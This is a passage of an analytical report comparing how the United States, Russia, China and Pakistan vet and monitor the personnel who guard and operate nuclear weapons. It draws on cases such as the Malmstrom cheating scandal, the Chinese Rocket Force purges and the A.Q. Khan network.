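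Thirteen launch officers averaged 4.4, as did 20 junior guards. One participant said of the work, "We just don't want to get in trouble." Chaitra Hardison, the study's lead author, found that even excellent performers feared one mistake would end their careers. She cautioned that the results needed confirmation in a larger group. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole crew force, and unhappy officers may have been more willing to take part.

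The disciplinary figures cover the whole missile force, so they do not have this weakness. The force's court-martial rate was 129% higher than the Air Force average in 2011 and 145% higher in 2012. Reported spousal abuse peaked in 2010 at 21 cases per 1,000 people, about twice the rate for the whole Air Force. An Air Force spokesman responded in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?* that misconduct rates were falling and that commanders should also consider studies with larger samples. Strict commanders could also account for part of the difference in court-martial rates, since they send more cases to court.

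CBS News cites a survey by a former launch officer at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, in which 71 of 99 launch officers said they had not chosen the assignment. Another former officer said his peers considered the threat of full-scale nuclear war nonexistent, though they spent their days practicing for it.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

In August 2013, Air Force criminal investigators began looking into two lieutenants in administrative jobs who were suspected of dealing drugs. The lieutenants had allegedly exchanged messages with 11 other people about ecstasy, amphetamines and synthetic drugs. According to the Center for Public Integrity, three of the 11 were launch officers, two at Malmstrom and one at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. In 2016, the Air Force investigated LSD use among airmen at F.E. Warren, including missile guards.

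When the investigators seized phones at Malmstrom, they found that launch officers had been sending one another answers to their monthly proficiency tests for nearly two years. The tests covered missile operations, code handling and how to carry out a launch order. Ten officers had sent or received a classified answer without protecting it.

A separate command investigation confirmed misconduct by 79 officers. Lowther (2015), a member of the investigating team, reports in *A year later* that none of the officers had cheated to pass. They wanted perfect scores because commanders used the results to decide promotions and treated anything less as a failure. He traces the wider problem to two decades of neglect after the Cold War, which left the missile force short of money, staff and a sense of purpose.

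The PRP's duty to report colleagues did not expose the cheating, and without the drug investigation it might have continued for years. PBS noted that in 2013 a review had rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional." The colonel in charge of Malmstrom's missiles resigned, complaining that no airman had come forward. But in a survey at the base, 60% of respondents said that squadron leaders knew about the sharing, so a report might only have told some supervisors what they already knew.

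The Air Force removed nine other commanders at the base and formally punished 16 of the officers. Most of the rest received reprimands or similar paperwork. It then changed the system that had rewarded the cheating. The monthly tests became pass/fail, and later the Air Force replaced them with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without penalty. It also shifted $160 million to the missile force and funded 1,102 new posts in the command responsible for bombers and missiles.

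Lowther returned to the three missile bases a year later and interviewed more than 50 people. He found that the Air Force had carried out or begun 98% of the more than 300 recommendations from a panel of airmen. He was not a detached observer, but he also reported that some experienced officers expected the money and staff to go elsewhere once new commanders arrived.

### The bases in 2025 and 2026

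Morale has been hard to track since then, partly because the military's own tools for measuring it are poor. A later report in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* series included an appendix on why command climate surveys, the questionnaires commanders use to gauge the mood of their units, are a limited measure of morale.

Recent news from F.E. Warren suggests continuing strain, at least among the guards. In December 2025 the Air Force removed the commander of a squadron that protects missile convoys and maintenance crews, at his own request, after several deaths connected with airmen at the base. Stassis (2025), in *Security squadron commander relieved of duty after airmen fatalities*, quotes an official statement citing a "professional disagreement" over unit actions. The commander had said he could not carry out his duties and did not feel comfortable serving in the group. The base refused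 to give details, so it is unclear whether working conditions were connected to the deaths.

Crews also have reasons to worry about their health. In August 2026 an airman doing a routine inspection at F.E. Warren found and was exposed to residue of PCBs, a group of chemicals that can cause cancer, on a kit used to test missile communications. He reported it, and the command told all its units to stop using the kits (Stassis 2026, *Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers*). The reporting system worked quickly in this case, but the airman had nothing to lose by speaking up.

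### The cost of asking for help

People with personal trouble face a harder choice. They must also report problems in their private lives, such as a pending divorce, an example that a colonel who helped oversee the program gave to Colón-Francia and Fortner. He advised, "when in doubt, report it." But a person who follows this advice gives the commander a reason to suspend her, and if she is suspended, her colleagues must cover her shifts.

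Before 2014, even minor matters could lead to suspension. Some units took people off nuclear duty for a broken finger, or for an eye appointment because the drops might leave them sensitive to light. Many suspended anyone who saw a doctor or dentist off base until the medical staff cleared them to return. This gave people a reason to hide the health problems the program was meant to find, and some of the most conscientious skipped examinations and treatment they needed so as not to let their teams down.

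Some commanders avoided identifying or removing unreliable personnel because they did not want to lose staff. Abrams describes an Air Force major who in 1969 kept three guards at work after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. Around 1980 an Army company commander ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program for three months because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he lost.

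After the cheating scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. GAO reports that the reviewers found the reliability programs too complex and burdensome, and that units were concentrating on passing inspections instead of judging people. The Pentagon rewrote its rules around the nine essential elements of reliability. The Air Force gave a central office much of the paperwork for new assignments and moved its guards to a separate program. Inspectors now spend less time auditing records and more time asking staff how they would handle specific situations.

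The Air Force also rewrote its manual to stress that commanders are in charge of the program, and left more decisions to them. These changes probably made it less risky to report a sprained ankle or a dental appointment. They helped much less with serious problems such as heavy drinking or suicidal thoughts, which can still lead to suspension.

The same is true of doubts about the mission. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Air Force generally refers officers who feel unable to launch a nuclear weapon to chaplains, lawyers or mental health clinicians. But candor could also end a nuclear career, since the services removed 10,132 people for poor attitude or lack of motivation. An officer who has doubts but wants to keep his job might prefer to discuss them with someone outside the service, who has no duty to report him.

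### Grievance and outside influence

Lowther argues that launch officers became more likely to make mistakes and deliberately break rules once they felt undervalued, and the court-martial figures are consistent with this. It seems reasonable to expect that unhappy officers would also be easier for an outsider to win over, but breaking rules for one's own convenience or advancement is very different from serving somebody else.

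The most suggestive case involves Major General Michael Carey, who commanded all 450 of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. On an official trip to Moscow in 2013, he drank heavily and complained that his force had the worst morale and that his superiors were not supporting him. He also spent most of an evening with a woman who sold cigars at his hotel. He later recalled that she had asked about physics and optics, and that he had thought "this normally doesn't happen." The Air Force's inspector general investigated, and Carey lost his command.

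The trip gave foreign intelligence an excellent opening, but nothing in the Center for Public Integrity's account indicates that Carey gave away secrets or that the woman worked for anyone but the shop. His grievance seems to have come from commitment to the job. CBS News reports that months before the trip, he had gone to the Air Force's top general about misconduct in the missile force and asked for faster ways to fix it.

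Most other aggrieved officers also appear to have stayed loyal. A Pentagon advisory board surveyed more than 8,000 nuclear personnel in 2008 and found that only 37% of those in the Air Force wanted to do nuclear deterrence work until they retired, compared with 62% in the Navy and 83% in the Army. If discontent alone turned people, the Air Force should have had far more traitors than anyone has found. The officers who cheated at Malmstrom were trying to get ahead in the service. No publicly documented case shows an outsider turning an American missile officer through grievance alone. Christopher Cooke, the launch officer who took secrets to the Soviet embassy around 1980, went there uninvited.

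The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence, since people who were turned and never caught would not be known. But even if low morale did raise the risk, it would be a poor warning sign because it is so common. A commander who suspended every discontented officer would lose much of the crew force and might still miss the one who posed a threat.

There is better evidence that members of a discontented unit stop telling their leaders about problems. Dozens of officers at Malmstrom knew about the cheating, and some believed their superiors knew and did not care. In a unit like that, crewmates might know about an officer's troubling friendship with an outsider and never report it, even if the officer himself was content.

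## Political loyalty as the test in Russia and China

American commanders rely largely on crewmates to notice an outsider's influence, but Russia and China also assign officers specifically to watch the politics and personal contacts of their troops, including those in nuclear units. Their main concern is loyalty, while the PRP's detailed rules deal mostly with whether a person functions reliably.

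An officer can be reliable at his job without being politically loyal in the sense his superiors want. The BBC's *Russian deserter reveals war secrets of guarding nuclear base* describes a former officer, given the false name Anton, who guarded nuclear weapons at a secret base. By his account, his unit could react to an alarm within two minutes, and he kept doing his job when the base went on full combat alert on the first day of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Shortly afterward, his superiors ordered him to lecture his soldiers from written guidelines that, he says, described Ukrainian civilians as combatants whom Russia should destroy. He refused, and they transferred him to an assault brigade.

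In *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*, William Moon describes drinking among some Russian warhead crews. Moon is a former manager of the American aid program that helped Russia secure its warheads until 2013. When Russian tests found that a crew member had been drinking, his superiors took him off the next operation, usually without punishing him. They presumably trusted his loyalty and doubted only whether he was fit to work that day.

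### Selecting Russia's warhead keepers

The Strategic Rocket Forces operate Russia's land-based missiles, while the Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate stores, guards and transports warheads for all the services. More is publicly known about the directorate because its officers spent more than a decade comparing screening methods with Americans.

The Americans offered help because they worried that low pay might make Russian officers easy to bribe. A Russian television program later reported that officers at the directorate's sites earned no more than $70 a month in the mid-1990s. The directorate replied that it monitored all its people closely, but it accepted equipment and training. The United States eventually supplied 33 polygraph systems and 92,200 cups for drug tests, and trained 74 polygraph operators. It also released a lightly redacted copy of the PRP directive, which the directorate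 used in writing its own rules, so the two systems have more in common than the countries' politics would suggest.

General Igor Valynkin, who ran the directorate in this period, recruited top students and reportedly interviewed every new candidate himself. Candidates also took drug, alcohol and polygraph tests. Lieutenant Colonel Sergei Mezhuyev, the deputy head for political work at a nuclear training center, gave the official version in Interfax's *Psychologists controlling personnel of Russian Defense Ministry's nuclear facilities*, a news report from the years of American aid. He said that specialists went through psychological screening when they entered a military college, again at his center, and once more before they received clearance for nuclear work. The polygraph required consent, but Mezhuyev said that "rejection is also a result," and those who refused were usually offered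 a different job.

He also claimed that the system ensured "100 percent reliability" of the human factor. He gave no figures, and no known method of screening people is that accurate. Deborah Yarsike Ball, writing for the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia while Valynkin still ran the directorate, warned against accepting such assurances uncritically. She argued that the Russian military's wider troubles were a reason to worry about its nuclear units too. Moon's account deserves more weight than Mezhuyev's because Moon saw part of the system at work, though his hosts chose what to show him.

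The Russians put most of their effort into checking people just before a task, such as a guard shift or a journey with warheads. They looked for signs of alcohol, drugs, stress or psychological instability. They were less interested in American blood-alcohol tests than in whether the Americans had a test for hangovers, which the Americans did not. During one field exercise, American visitors saw a "relaxation" tent where soldiers took a computer test of their reaction times. Soldiers whose results suggested stress could sleep or listen to calming music until they were ready to retake the test and return to duty.

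The American program used random testing to find and remove people with lasting problems, while the Russian checks were better suited to catching temporary impairment. A man who had turned against the state but was sober and well rested would probably pass the Russian checks.

Moon's account covers warhead storage sites, including some at Strategic Rocket Forces bases, but it does not describe how Russia selects its missile launch crews. The crews may go through similar tests, but there is less evidence for this.

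### Closed towns, political officers and the FSB

Much of the monitoring happens through living arrangements. The directorate discouraged people from moving between bases, so most spent the bulk of their careers at one remote site. Their housing came with the job, and they generally stayed in the same community after they retired. Families knew one another well and, in Moon's view, would quickly notice odd behavior or a stranger. American officers move more often, so their colleagues have less time to learn what is normal for them.

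Anton describes similar conditions in 2022. He says everyone at his base was a professional soldier and took lie-detector tests. He had to make sure his soldiers brought no phones onto the base. Anyone who wanted a visit from his parents had to ask the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, three months ahead. The BBC saw documents confirming Anton's unit, rank and base but could not verify all the events he described. As a deserter he has reason to criticize the system, though he spoke of parts of it with some pride.

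The Soviet security police guarded the secrets of the bomb program from its early years, and the FSB inherited that work. Its military counterintelligence officers work alongside the armed forces, looking for spies, leaks and suspicious contacts. Because they answer to the FSB, a unit commander cannot easily suppress what they find.

Political officers have a different task. From 1919 to 1991, the Communist Party used the Soviet forces' Main Political Directorate to teach soldiers its views and monitor their opinions. In July 2018, President Vladimir Putin established a successor, the Main Military-Political Directorate, which is led by a deputy defense minister and is meant to instill loyalty to the government. Some Western analysts infer from such efforts that Russia's leaders do not fully trust their soldiers. The lecture Anton refused to give was the same kind of work, although he does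 not say who wrote the guidelines.

Closeness and political supervision do not always produce a healthy unit. In 2019 a soldier at Gornyy, a garrison in eastern Siberia, shot and killed eight other servicemen. Russian Defense Policy, a blog about the Russian military, discusses the killings in connection with hazing and says they happened in a unit with "a critically serious mission." It also cites a report that bad officers often end up in that remote region. A Defense Ministry source told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that the military would set up "sociological centers" to assess the "moral-political situation" in its units. Isolation keeps strangers out of such places, but it may also hide abuse from people who could stop it.

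The 12th Main Directorate relies on procedures and physical barriers as well as loyalty. The Russians used three people for work on a warhead, one more than the United States requires, with a supervisor watching the other two. At the points where warheads moved between trains and trucks, the directorate insisted on bulletproof glass between the train's guards and the site's guards to prevent them from colluding, even though both groups had the same clearances and the same access to warheads.

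Its officers also thought the Americans trusted technology too much. During a visit to the US Navy base at Kings Bay, Georgia, in January 2001, two of them switched identity badges, and the contractor checking photographs let both through. When they revealed the trick, the guards drew machine guns. The Navy never invited the directorate back to any of its nuclear weapons bases. The same trick would probably have failed at a Russian site where everyone knows everyone else.

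### The Party inside China's missile force

China's land-based nuclear missiles belong to the Rocket Force, a branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA owes its loyalty to the Communist Party, not the state (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*). An officer who loves his country and does excellent work could therefore still fail the loyalty test.

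Outsiders have not had the kind of access to the Rocket Force that Americans had in Russia. Public knowledge of its screening comes mainly from regulations for the whole Chinese military, which show what officials are supposed to do. The conscription rules require a political examination of every recruit, covering his conduct, political affiliation and religious beliefs, along with the political records of his close relatives and main social contacts. Units with sensitive work apply stricter standards.

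Scrutiny of private life continues after enlistment. A soldier who wants to marry needs approval from his unit's political staff, who look into the partner's background. Soldiers must register their mobile phones with their units, which limit where and when they may use them. Regulations from 2010 also barred soldiers from looking for friends, jobs or marriage partners through public media. The ban addressed the danger of a stranger gradually winning a soldier's trust online more directly than anything in the PRP, though such a ban is hard to enforce when soldiers are on leave.

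Political control also shapes how units make decisions. Each major command has a commander, who focuses on training and operations, and a political commissar, who makes sure the unit follows the Party's ideology and directives. The two typically hold the same grade and rank. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, which makes important decisions collectively, including those about personnel. Smaller units have Party branches. In principle, pairing a commander with a commissar works as a political version of the two-person rule, because each can notice if the other is becoming disloyal.

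### The fall of the Rocket Force commanders

Events since 2023 cast doubt on how well this arrangement works at the top. In July of that year, China replaced the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and its political commissar at the same time. Military sources told the South China Morning Post that Li and other senior commanders were under investigation (*China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief*). The new commander came from the navy and the new commissar from a regional command, which suggests China's leader, Xi Jinping, distrusted the missile force's own senior officers.

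That December, nine generals lost their seats in the national legislature. Five were past or serving top commanders of the Rocket Force, the South China Morning Post reported, and the legislature gave no reason for the removals. The new commander, Wang Houbin, lasted about two years. In October 2025 the Defense Ministry announced that he was one of nine senior officers expelled for "serious violations of Party discipline." *Replacement Removed* (Erickson and Sharman, 2025) reports that he was also officially accused of "serious financial crimes."

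All four men who commanded the Rocket Force between its creation in 2015 and Wang's expulsion have now fallen.

| Commander | In command | Official action | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe | 2015–2017 | Suspended death sentence, May 2026 | Accepting bribes |
| Zhou Yaning | 2017–2022 | Loss of legislature seat, December 2023 | None given at the time |
| Li Yuchao | 2022–2023 | Expulsion from the Party, July 2024 | Serious violations of discipline and law |
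| Wang Houbin | 2023–2025 | Expulsion, October 2025 | Violations of Party discipline and financial crimes |

Wei later became defense minister. Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026) reports that a military court convicted him of accepting bribes, and his successor, Li Shangfu, of accepting and offering them. Both received death sentences that will become life imprisonment without parole after two years. They were convicted only of graft, but Chinascope's *Former Chinese Defense Ministers Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu Sentenced to Death* reports that a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, also described the cases as a matter of political loyalty.

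Accusations of disloyalty have since become more explicit, though the most prominent targets served outside the Rocket Force. In September 2026 the Party leadership expelled Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the military, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two had formed cliques, been "disloyal and dishonest to the Party," and accepted bribes for helping others gain promotion. The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reported that *PLA Daily* said removing them had eliminated a political danger.

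In this official language, corruption and disloyalty are hard to separate. A general who sells promotions gains followers who owe him their positions, so the Party can treat his bribes as a political threat. A charge of disloyalty is therefore little evidence of what he believed. In the published charges described here, no general is accused of serving a foreign power.

Lin and colleagues counted 36 Chinese generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. They listed another 65 as missing or potentially purged because these officers had failed to appear at important meetings. Some of the 65 may have been ill or may return to duty. Fravel used the same data in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* to estimate that the purges had affected about 52% of senior leadership positions.

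The Rocket Force suffered most from the purges. One major cause was an investigation into corrupt procurement that dated back to 2015, when the force took its present form. For years, commissars and Party committees must have missed the corruption, tolerated it or taken part in it. The purges also reached people responsible for judging everyone else, including political commissars, the head of the department that oversees political work, and two leaders of the military's discipline inspection commission.

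The Party presents the removals as a success that has purified the military. If the charges are true, it did eventually find wrongdoing, but its vetting before promotion looks poor. Lin and colleagues found that investigators appear to have looked into 32 of the 35 three-star officers whom Xi had promoted since 2020. Replacing so many officers takes time, and in August 2026 observers told CNA (*What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild*, 2026) that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many senior posts.

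These figures cover only the top ranks, because too little is public about the lower ranks. Junior officers who work with missiles have fewer chances to sell contracts or promotions, and the purges do not show how well commissars know what these officers think.

### What political monitoring would notice

An American missile officer can keep a political doubt to himself for years, but Russian-style political instruction makes that harder. An officer who disagrees with the official views he has to teach must either say things he does not believe or reveal his disagreement. Anton had taken lie-detector tests, but the order to lecture brought his objection into the open. The tests did not necessarily fail, because he may have formed the objection only after the invasion began.

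Russia and China would also be more likely to notice or prevent foreign contacts. The American clearance system depends partly on what a person chooses to report, while a phone ban and advance approval of visitors limit contact directly. These restrictions work the same way whether the contact is a foreign spy, a domestic extremist or a machine, so nobody has to identify the contact first.

Even these systems appear to have difficulty detecting gradual conversion to a cause. At some point before September 2001, when Russia was worried about Chechen terrorism, the 12th Main Directorate asked its American partners how to detect extremist religious beliefs. Moon recalls that the Americans had no technique to offer and that the talks on this subject went no further. The directorate apparently wanted help even though it had polygraphs, close-knit garrisons and a powerful security service behind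 it.

Political officers would find it even harder to notice that an officer had been deceived. They look for people who depart from the official view, but a deceived officer may still agree with his government about everything else. If his false belief fits official doctrine, for example that an enemy is about to attack, his superiors may be especially slow to question it. A habit of agreeing with authority could then be dangerous in a job that requires independent judgment, as Stanislav Petrov's did on the night of the false missile warning.

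### Deterrence and concealment

The case for political surveillance is that an outsider who wants to change an officer's mind needs repeated private contact with him. Closed garrisons limit that contact, and regular polygraph tests make even a successful approach risky for the officer.

Anton's experience supports this argument. He now helps other soldiers flee, but he has stopped speaking to his friends at the nuclear base because, he says, they have to take lie-detector tests and any contact with him could lead to a criminal case. Fear of discovery has therefore cut serving nuclear guards off from a man who might have influenced them. Anton also believes he could not have left Russia if he had run away from the base, because the local FSB would have reacted decisively. He escaped after his superiors punished him for his views by transferring him to an ordinary brigade, where security was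 looser. The punishment thus made it easier for a man who knew the base to leave the country.

Critics can reply that surveillance teaches people to hide what they think. Anton stated his objection openly, and his superiors sent him to the kind of unit that often leads assaults. A colleague who shared his view and knew what had happened to him would have good reason to read out the lecture and keep quiet. Commanders would mistake that colleague's obedience for loyalty. The colleague might also become easier to recruit, since he would already be used to hiding his views and an outsider might be the only person he could talk to freely. No public study measures how often this happens in Russian or Chinese nuclear units, so the criticism rests on reasoning and a few accounts like Anton's.

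Political control can also reward false or self-serving accusations. If a charge of disloyalty can bring down a superior, his rivals gain by making one. Lin and colleagues note that observers suspect factional struggles lie behind some of the Chinese purges, but the official statements do not identify who first accused the generals, so outsiders can only infer the role of denunciation. If denunciation is common, investigators will waste time on quarrels, and officers will be wary of confiding in the people best placed to notice a real change in them.

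The evidence supports limiting officers' outside contact more than testing their beliefs. Restrictions on phones and visitors can work even if nobody knows what an officer thinks, though many American volunteers might not accept that much isolation. The political tests exposed Anton only because he was willing to say no, and in China four successive missile force commanders passed them before the Party purged them.

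## Screening for extremism in Pakistan, with India, Britain and France compared

The Russian officers who asked their American partners how to detect extremist religious beliefs never got an answer. Pakistani officials routinely examine the religious and political views of nuclear workers, and they claim they can tell an extremist from someone who is merely devout.

Militant groups have fought the Pakistani state for years and have found helpers inside its armed forces, so the claim is important. The arsenal is also growing. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan had about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. More warheads will probably mean more people building, moving and guarding them, and so more people for investigators to vet.

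### The Strategic Plans Division

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, before it had a formal system for controlling them. In February 2000 it announced a National Command Authority of senior politicians and officers, with a military body, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), as its secretariat. The SPD plans for the use of the weapons, oversees the laboratories, guards the sites and screens the staff. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai ran it until the end of 2013. Lavoy (2007) explains in *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* that a smuggling scandal in 2003 gave the army a reason and an opportunity to tighten its control over the scientists.

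Pakistan's reliability program began in 2003 or 2004, according to *'Some people sacked to keep N-programme safe'*, a 2015 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Officials periodically check every employee's family background, education, political affiliation and religious inclinations. Kidwai once estimated that 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, including 7,000 to 8,000 scientists, about 2,000 of whom had "critical knowledge." The total is far more than the American PRP covers, but it includes workers at laboratories and factories, whose American counterparts come under the HRP.

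Pakistan uses the names of both American programs, one for soldiers and one for civilians. Sources disagree about which name applies to which group, but Feroz Hassan Khan (2009), in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, calls the two programs identical. Khan is a retired brigadier who worked at the SPD, and his surname does not imply a relation to the smuggler in the 2003 scandal.

*Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (Clary, 2010) gives the fullest independent description of the screening. The SPD runs it with three intelligence agencies: the military's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), military intelligence and the Intelligence Bureau. They look into a person's friends, family, way of life and political views, and repeat the process every two years, sometimes with random checks in between. Feroz Khan describes annual, semiannual and quarterly reviews of clearances,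 along with counterintelligence teams that monitor personnel daily for the SPD. The two accounts may refer to different checks. By either account, Pakistani investigators re-examine a person's private life more often than every five years, the interval at which American missile officers must complete the questionnaire.

Clary also reports that, as of 2002, apparently only 5% of lower-level military personnel passed. The program had not officially started by then, so some form of screening must have preceded it. The low pass rate does not show why the other 95% failed, since an organization with many candidates and few posts can reject people merely because it has doubts about them.

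### Piety and extremism

An SPD general told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007, "We don't mind people being religious. But we don't want people with extreme thoughts." Feroz Khan told the same newspaper that the system could distinguish a "fundo," or fundamentalist, from someone who was simply pious.

The general gave the example of an electronics engineer who had handed out pamphlets for an ultraconservative Islamic party and urged colleagues to join him at a local mosque for its rallies. He had broken no law, but his superiors warned him and moved him out of a sensitive area, and later dismissed him. Security agents kept watching him and knew that he tutored students in a small room at the side of his house.

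An American commander would find it harder to remove someone for lawful political activity. But the engineer was easy to catch because he was trying to win over his colleagues. His superiors judged him by his conduct, and they would have had much less evidence against a quieter man with the same convictions.

The SPD also seems to ask about belief directly. In *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, the physicists Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016) list questions that nuclear institutions have reportedly put to applicants: what sect they are, whether they follow a spiritual leader, where they pray on Fridays and who leads the prayers, how many times a day they pray, and whether they belong to a religious party. They argue that no questionnaire can separate a strict but law-abiding Muslim from one who thinks his faith may justify violence. Long beards and prayer marks on the forehead have become common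 in the nuclear institutions, so visible devotion no longer singles anyone out, and a committed militant may hide his devotion.

Their objection is strong if the form is used alone, but weaker if the form is a starting point, because investigators can then check the named preacher and ask about a change of mosque between two reviews. The question on sect is harder to defend. Shias have to enter themselves under "any other," which Hoodbhoy and Mian take as a sign that the institutions discourage them. The Pakistani Taliban and al-Qaeda are Sunni movements, so turning away Shias would not keep out those movements' sympathizers.

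Zia Khan (2011), in *Testing 'religiosity'*, reported that religious screening in the armed forces and the nuclear institutes had "hardly delivered any results." The government was then planning similar checks on the police, because a bodyguard of Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, had just murdered him. The lack of results may mean that the screeners missed the extremists or that there were few to find.

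Officials now describe the program differently to foreigners. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Overview of Pakistan's Nuclear Security Regime* (2024) presents it as a way to identify "at-risk employees" before they become a threat, and to ensure that people in sensitive jobs are balanced in personality, behavior, health and professional traits. Nearly all of this would be familiar to an American certifying official. The ministry's description mentions neither religion nor politics, but investigators may still ask about them.

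### The scientists who met bin Laden

In August 2001, two retired scientists from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden and his deputy in Afghanistan. They discussed nuclear weapons and devices for spreading radioactive material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). After the United States raised the matter that autumn, Pakistani authorities detained and questioned both men. The authorities brought no criminal charges but placed them under house arrest in 2002.

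Neither man was in the nuclear program by then, and the reliability program did not yet exist. But Mahmood was well known for extreme views about science and Islam, and in 1999 his superiors demoted him, partly for his radicalism, as a good screening program should. He then took early retirement, which left him with his knowledge but no supervisor or colleagues to keep an eye on him. He founded a charity, which became the cover for his dealings with al-Qaeda.

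Pakistan has since tried to close this gap. A 2010 law allows the SPD to investigate suspicious conduct by retired as well as serving staff, and sets a prison term of up to 25 years for leaking secrets. Hoodbhoy and Mian write that intelligence agencies also monitor scientists after they retire. Clary expected this monitoring to become harder as the number of retirees with sensitive knowledge grew.

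### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, by contrast, was a senior insider who led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium and directed the secret purchasing network that supplied it. He then used a similar network to sell enrichment designs and materials to Libya, North Korea and Iran, until the scheme came to light in 2003 and 2004.

No screening applied to A. Q. Khan. Clary reports that the most senior people in the nuclear organizations were exempt, and that Khan oversaw the security staff at his own laboratory. Feroz Khan adds that the early security system aimed to protect the scientists' autonomy, so managers had no authority to question the scientists' motives or practices. After the scandal, the SPD took over the guarding of the laboratories' inner areas, and Clary thinks the SPD also ended the exemption. The Express Tribune's *Employees dismissed to keep Pakistan's nuclear programme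 safe* (2015) reports that at least 12 people with links to A. Q. Khan lost their jobs before the reliability program began.

Khan would probably have passed a test for religious extremism anyway. Al-Qaeda approached his network for help and got none. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, describes the weapons program as the creation of secular soldiers and scientists who cared more about professional excellence, national glory and money than about religion. Checks on personal finances, which screening now includes, would have had a better chance of stopping him, provided somebody had the authority to act on them.

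### The attacks on naval bases

In May 2011 militants broke into the Mehran naval base in Karachi and fought off hundreds of troops for 18 hours. They seemed to know the layout in detail. The authorities arrested the dismissed navy commando Kamran Ahmed and his younger brother, and naval officials told a parliamentary committee that insiders had been involved. Hoodbhoy and Mian consider the attack directly relevant to nuclear security because the base was so heavily guarded, but they do not indicate that Ahmed or the unnamed insiders ever had nuclear duties.

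In September 2014, attackers with accomplices in the navy tried to seize the frigate *Zulfiqar* at the Karachi dockyard. Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch claimed responsibility, and in 2016 a naval court sentenced five officers to death over the plot. The *Zulfiqar* was a conventional warship, so the case is evidence about the navy's ordinary vetting rather than the SPD's.

None of the people named in these four episodes is known to have passed the SPD's screening and then betrayed it. The episodes still matter because the SPD takes its officers from the same armed forces. Air force and army personnel took part in two attempts to kill President Pervez Musharraf in 2003. In 2012 a court-martial convicted Brigadier Ali Khan of having ties to Hizb-ut-Tahrir, a radical group that wants a global caliphate. He reportedly came from a family with three generations of military service and had a strong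 professional record, so an investigator who looked only at his background and work would have found good reason to trust him.

### The dispute over the program

The Arms Control Association's *"Trust Us" Is Not Enough in Pakistan* reprints letters in which the two sides argued directly in 2008. Kenneth Luongo, a former adviser to the US energy secretary, and Naeem Salik, a retired brigadier who had worked at the SPD, had written an article saying that Pakistan's nuclear security had shown no systemic failure. Pervez Hoodbhoy, one of the two physicists, was replying to that article.

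Defenders of the program can point out that nobody has reported an attempt to seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon and that there is no credible evidence that militants have obtained weapons material, as Hoodbhoy and Mian themselves acknowledge. Feroz Khan adds that the army is half a million strong and that Pakistani voters have repeatedly rejected religious parties. He worries that alarm in the West could make Pakistan guard its weapons against an American seizure when it should be concentrating on internal threats.

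Other safeguards limit what one disloyal person could do. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading weapons scientist, has said that Pakistan stores each weapon in three or four parts, each at a different location. Former SPD officials describe a two-person rule that becomes a three-person rule for some tasks. American officials have mostly been reassuring. In a 2025 assessment quoted by Deccan Herald, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Pakistan was maintaining the security of its nuclear materials and command system.

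But these facts are weak evidence about the quality of the screening, because weapons kept in pieces behind several layers of guards might have stayed safe even with mediocre vetting. Outsiders' confidence is also based on limited knowledge. Admiral Michael Mullen, then America's top military officer, told the Senate in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the director of national intelligence listed the arsenal's security among the most critical gaps in American intelligence.

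Hoodbhoy mainly argues that procedures are only as good as the men who carry them out. For more than 25 years the army supported Islamist fighters as proxies in Afghanistan and Kashmir, and he believes this spread extremism in parts of the military and the intelligence services. Those institutions now do the screening. Kidwai has said that the SPD "is not an island" but part of the larger military. *Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI)*, a 2026 profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), confirms that the ISI's core staff are military officers too. An investigator who sympathizes with a cause may not see another man's sympathy for it as a warning sign, and one who belongs to the cause may cover for him.

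Luongo and Salik replied that many nuclear states have lived through political violence. The United States lost a president to an assassin and failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet it kept control of its weapons. This is a fair answer to the claim that an unstable country must have insecure weapons. It does not address the risk that nuclear guards may sympathize with extremists, because the September 11 hijackers are not thought to have had sympathizers among the guards of American warheads.

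Screening can also miss shared beliefs that are not religious. In 1989 seven senior Pakistani officers visited Hoodbhoy's university to discuss nuclear strategy. One said Pakistan should use nuclear weapons only if its army faced defeat, because "we cannot allow ourselves to be dishonored," and the others agreed. An investigator comparing any one of them with his colleagues would have found nothing unusual.

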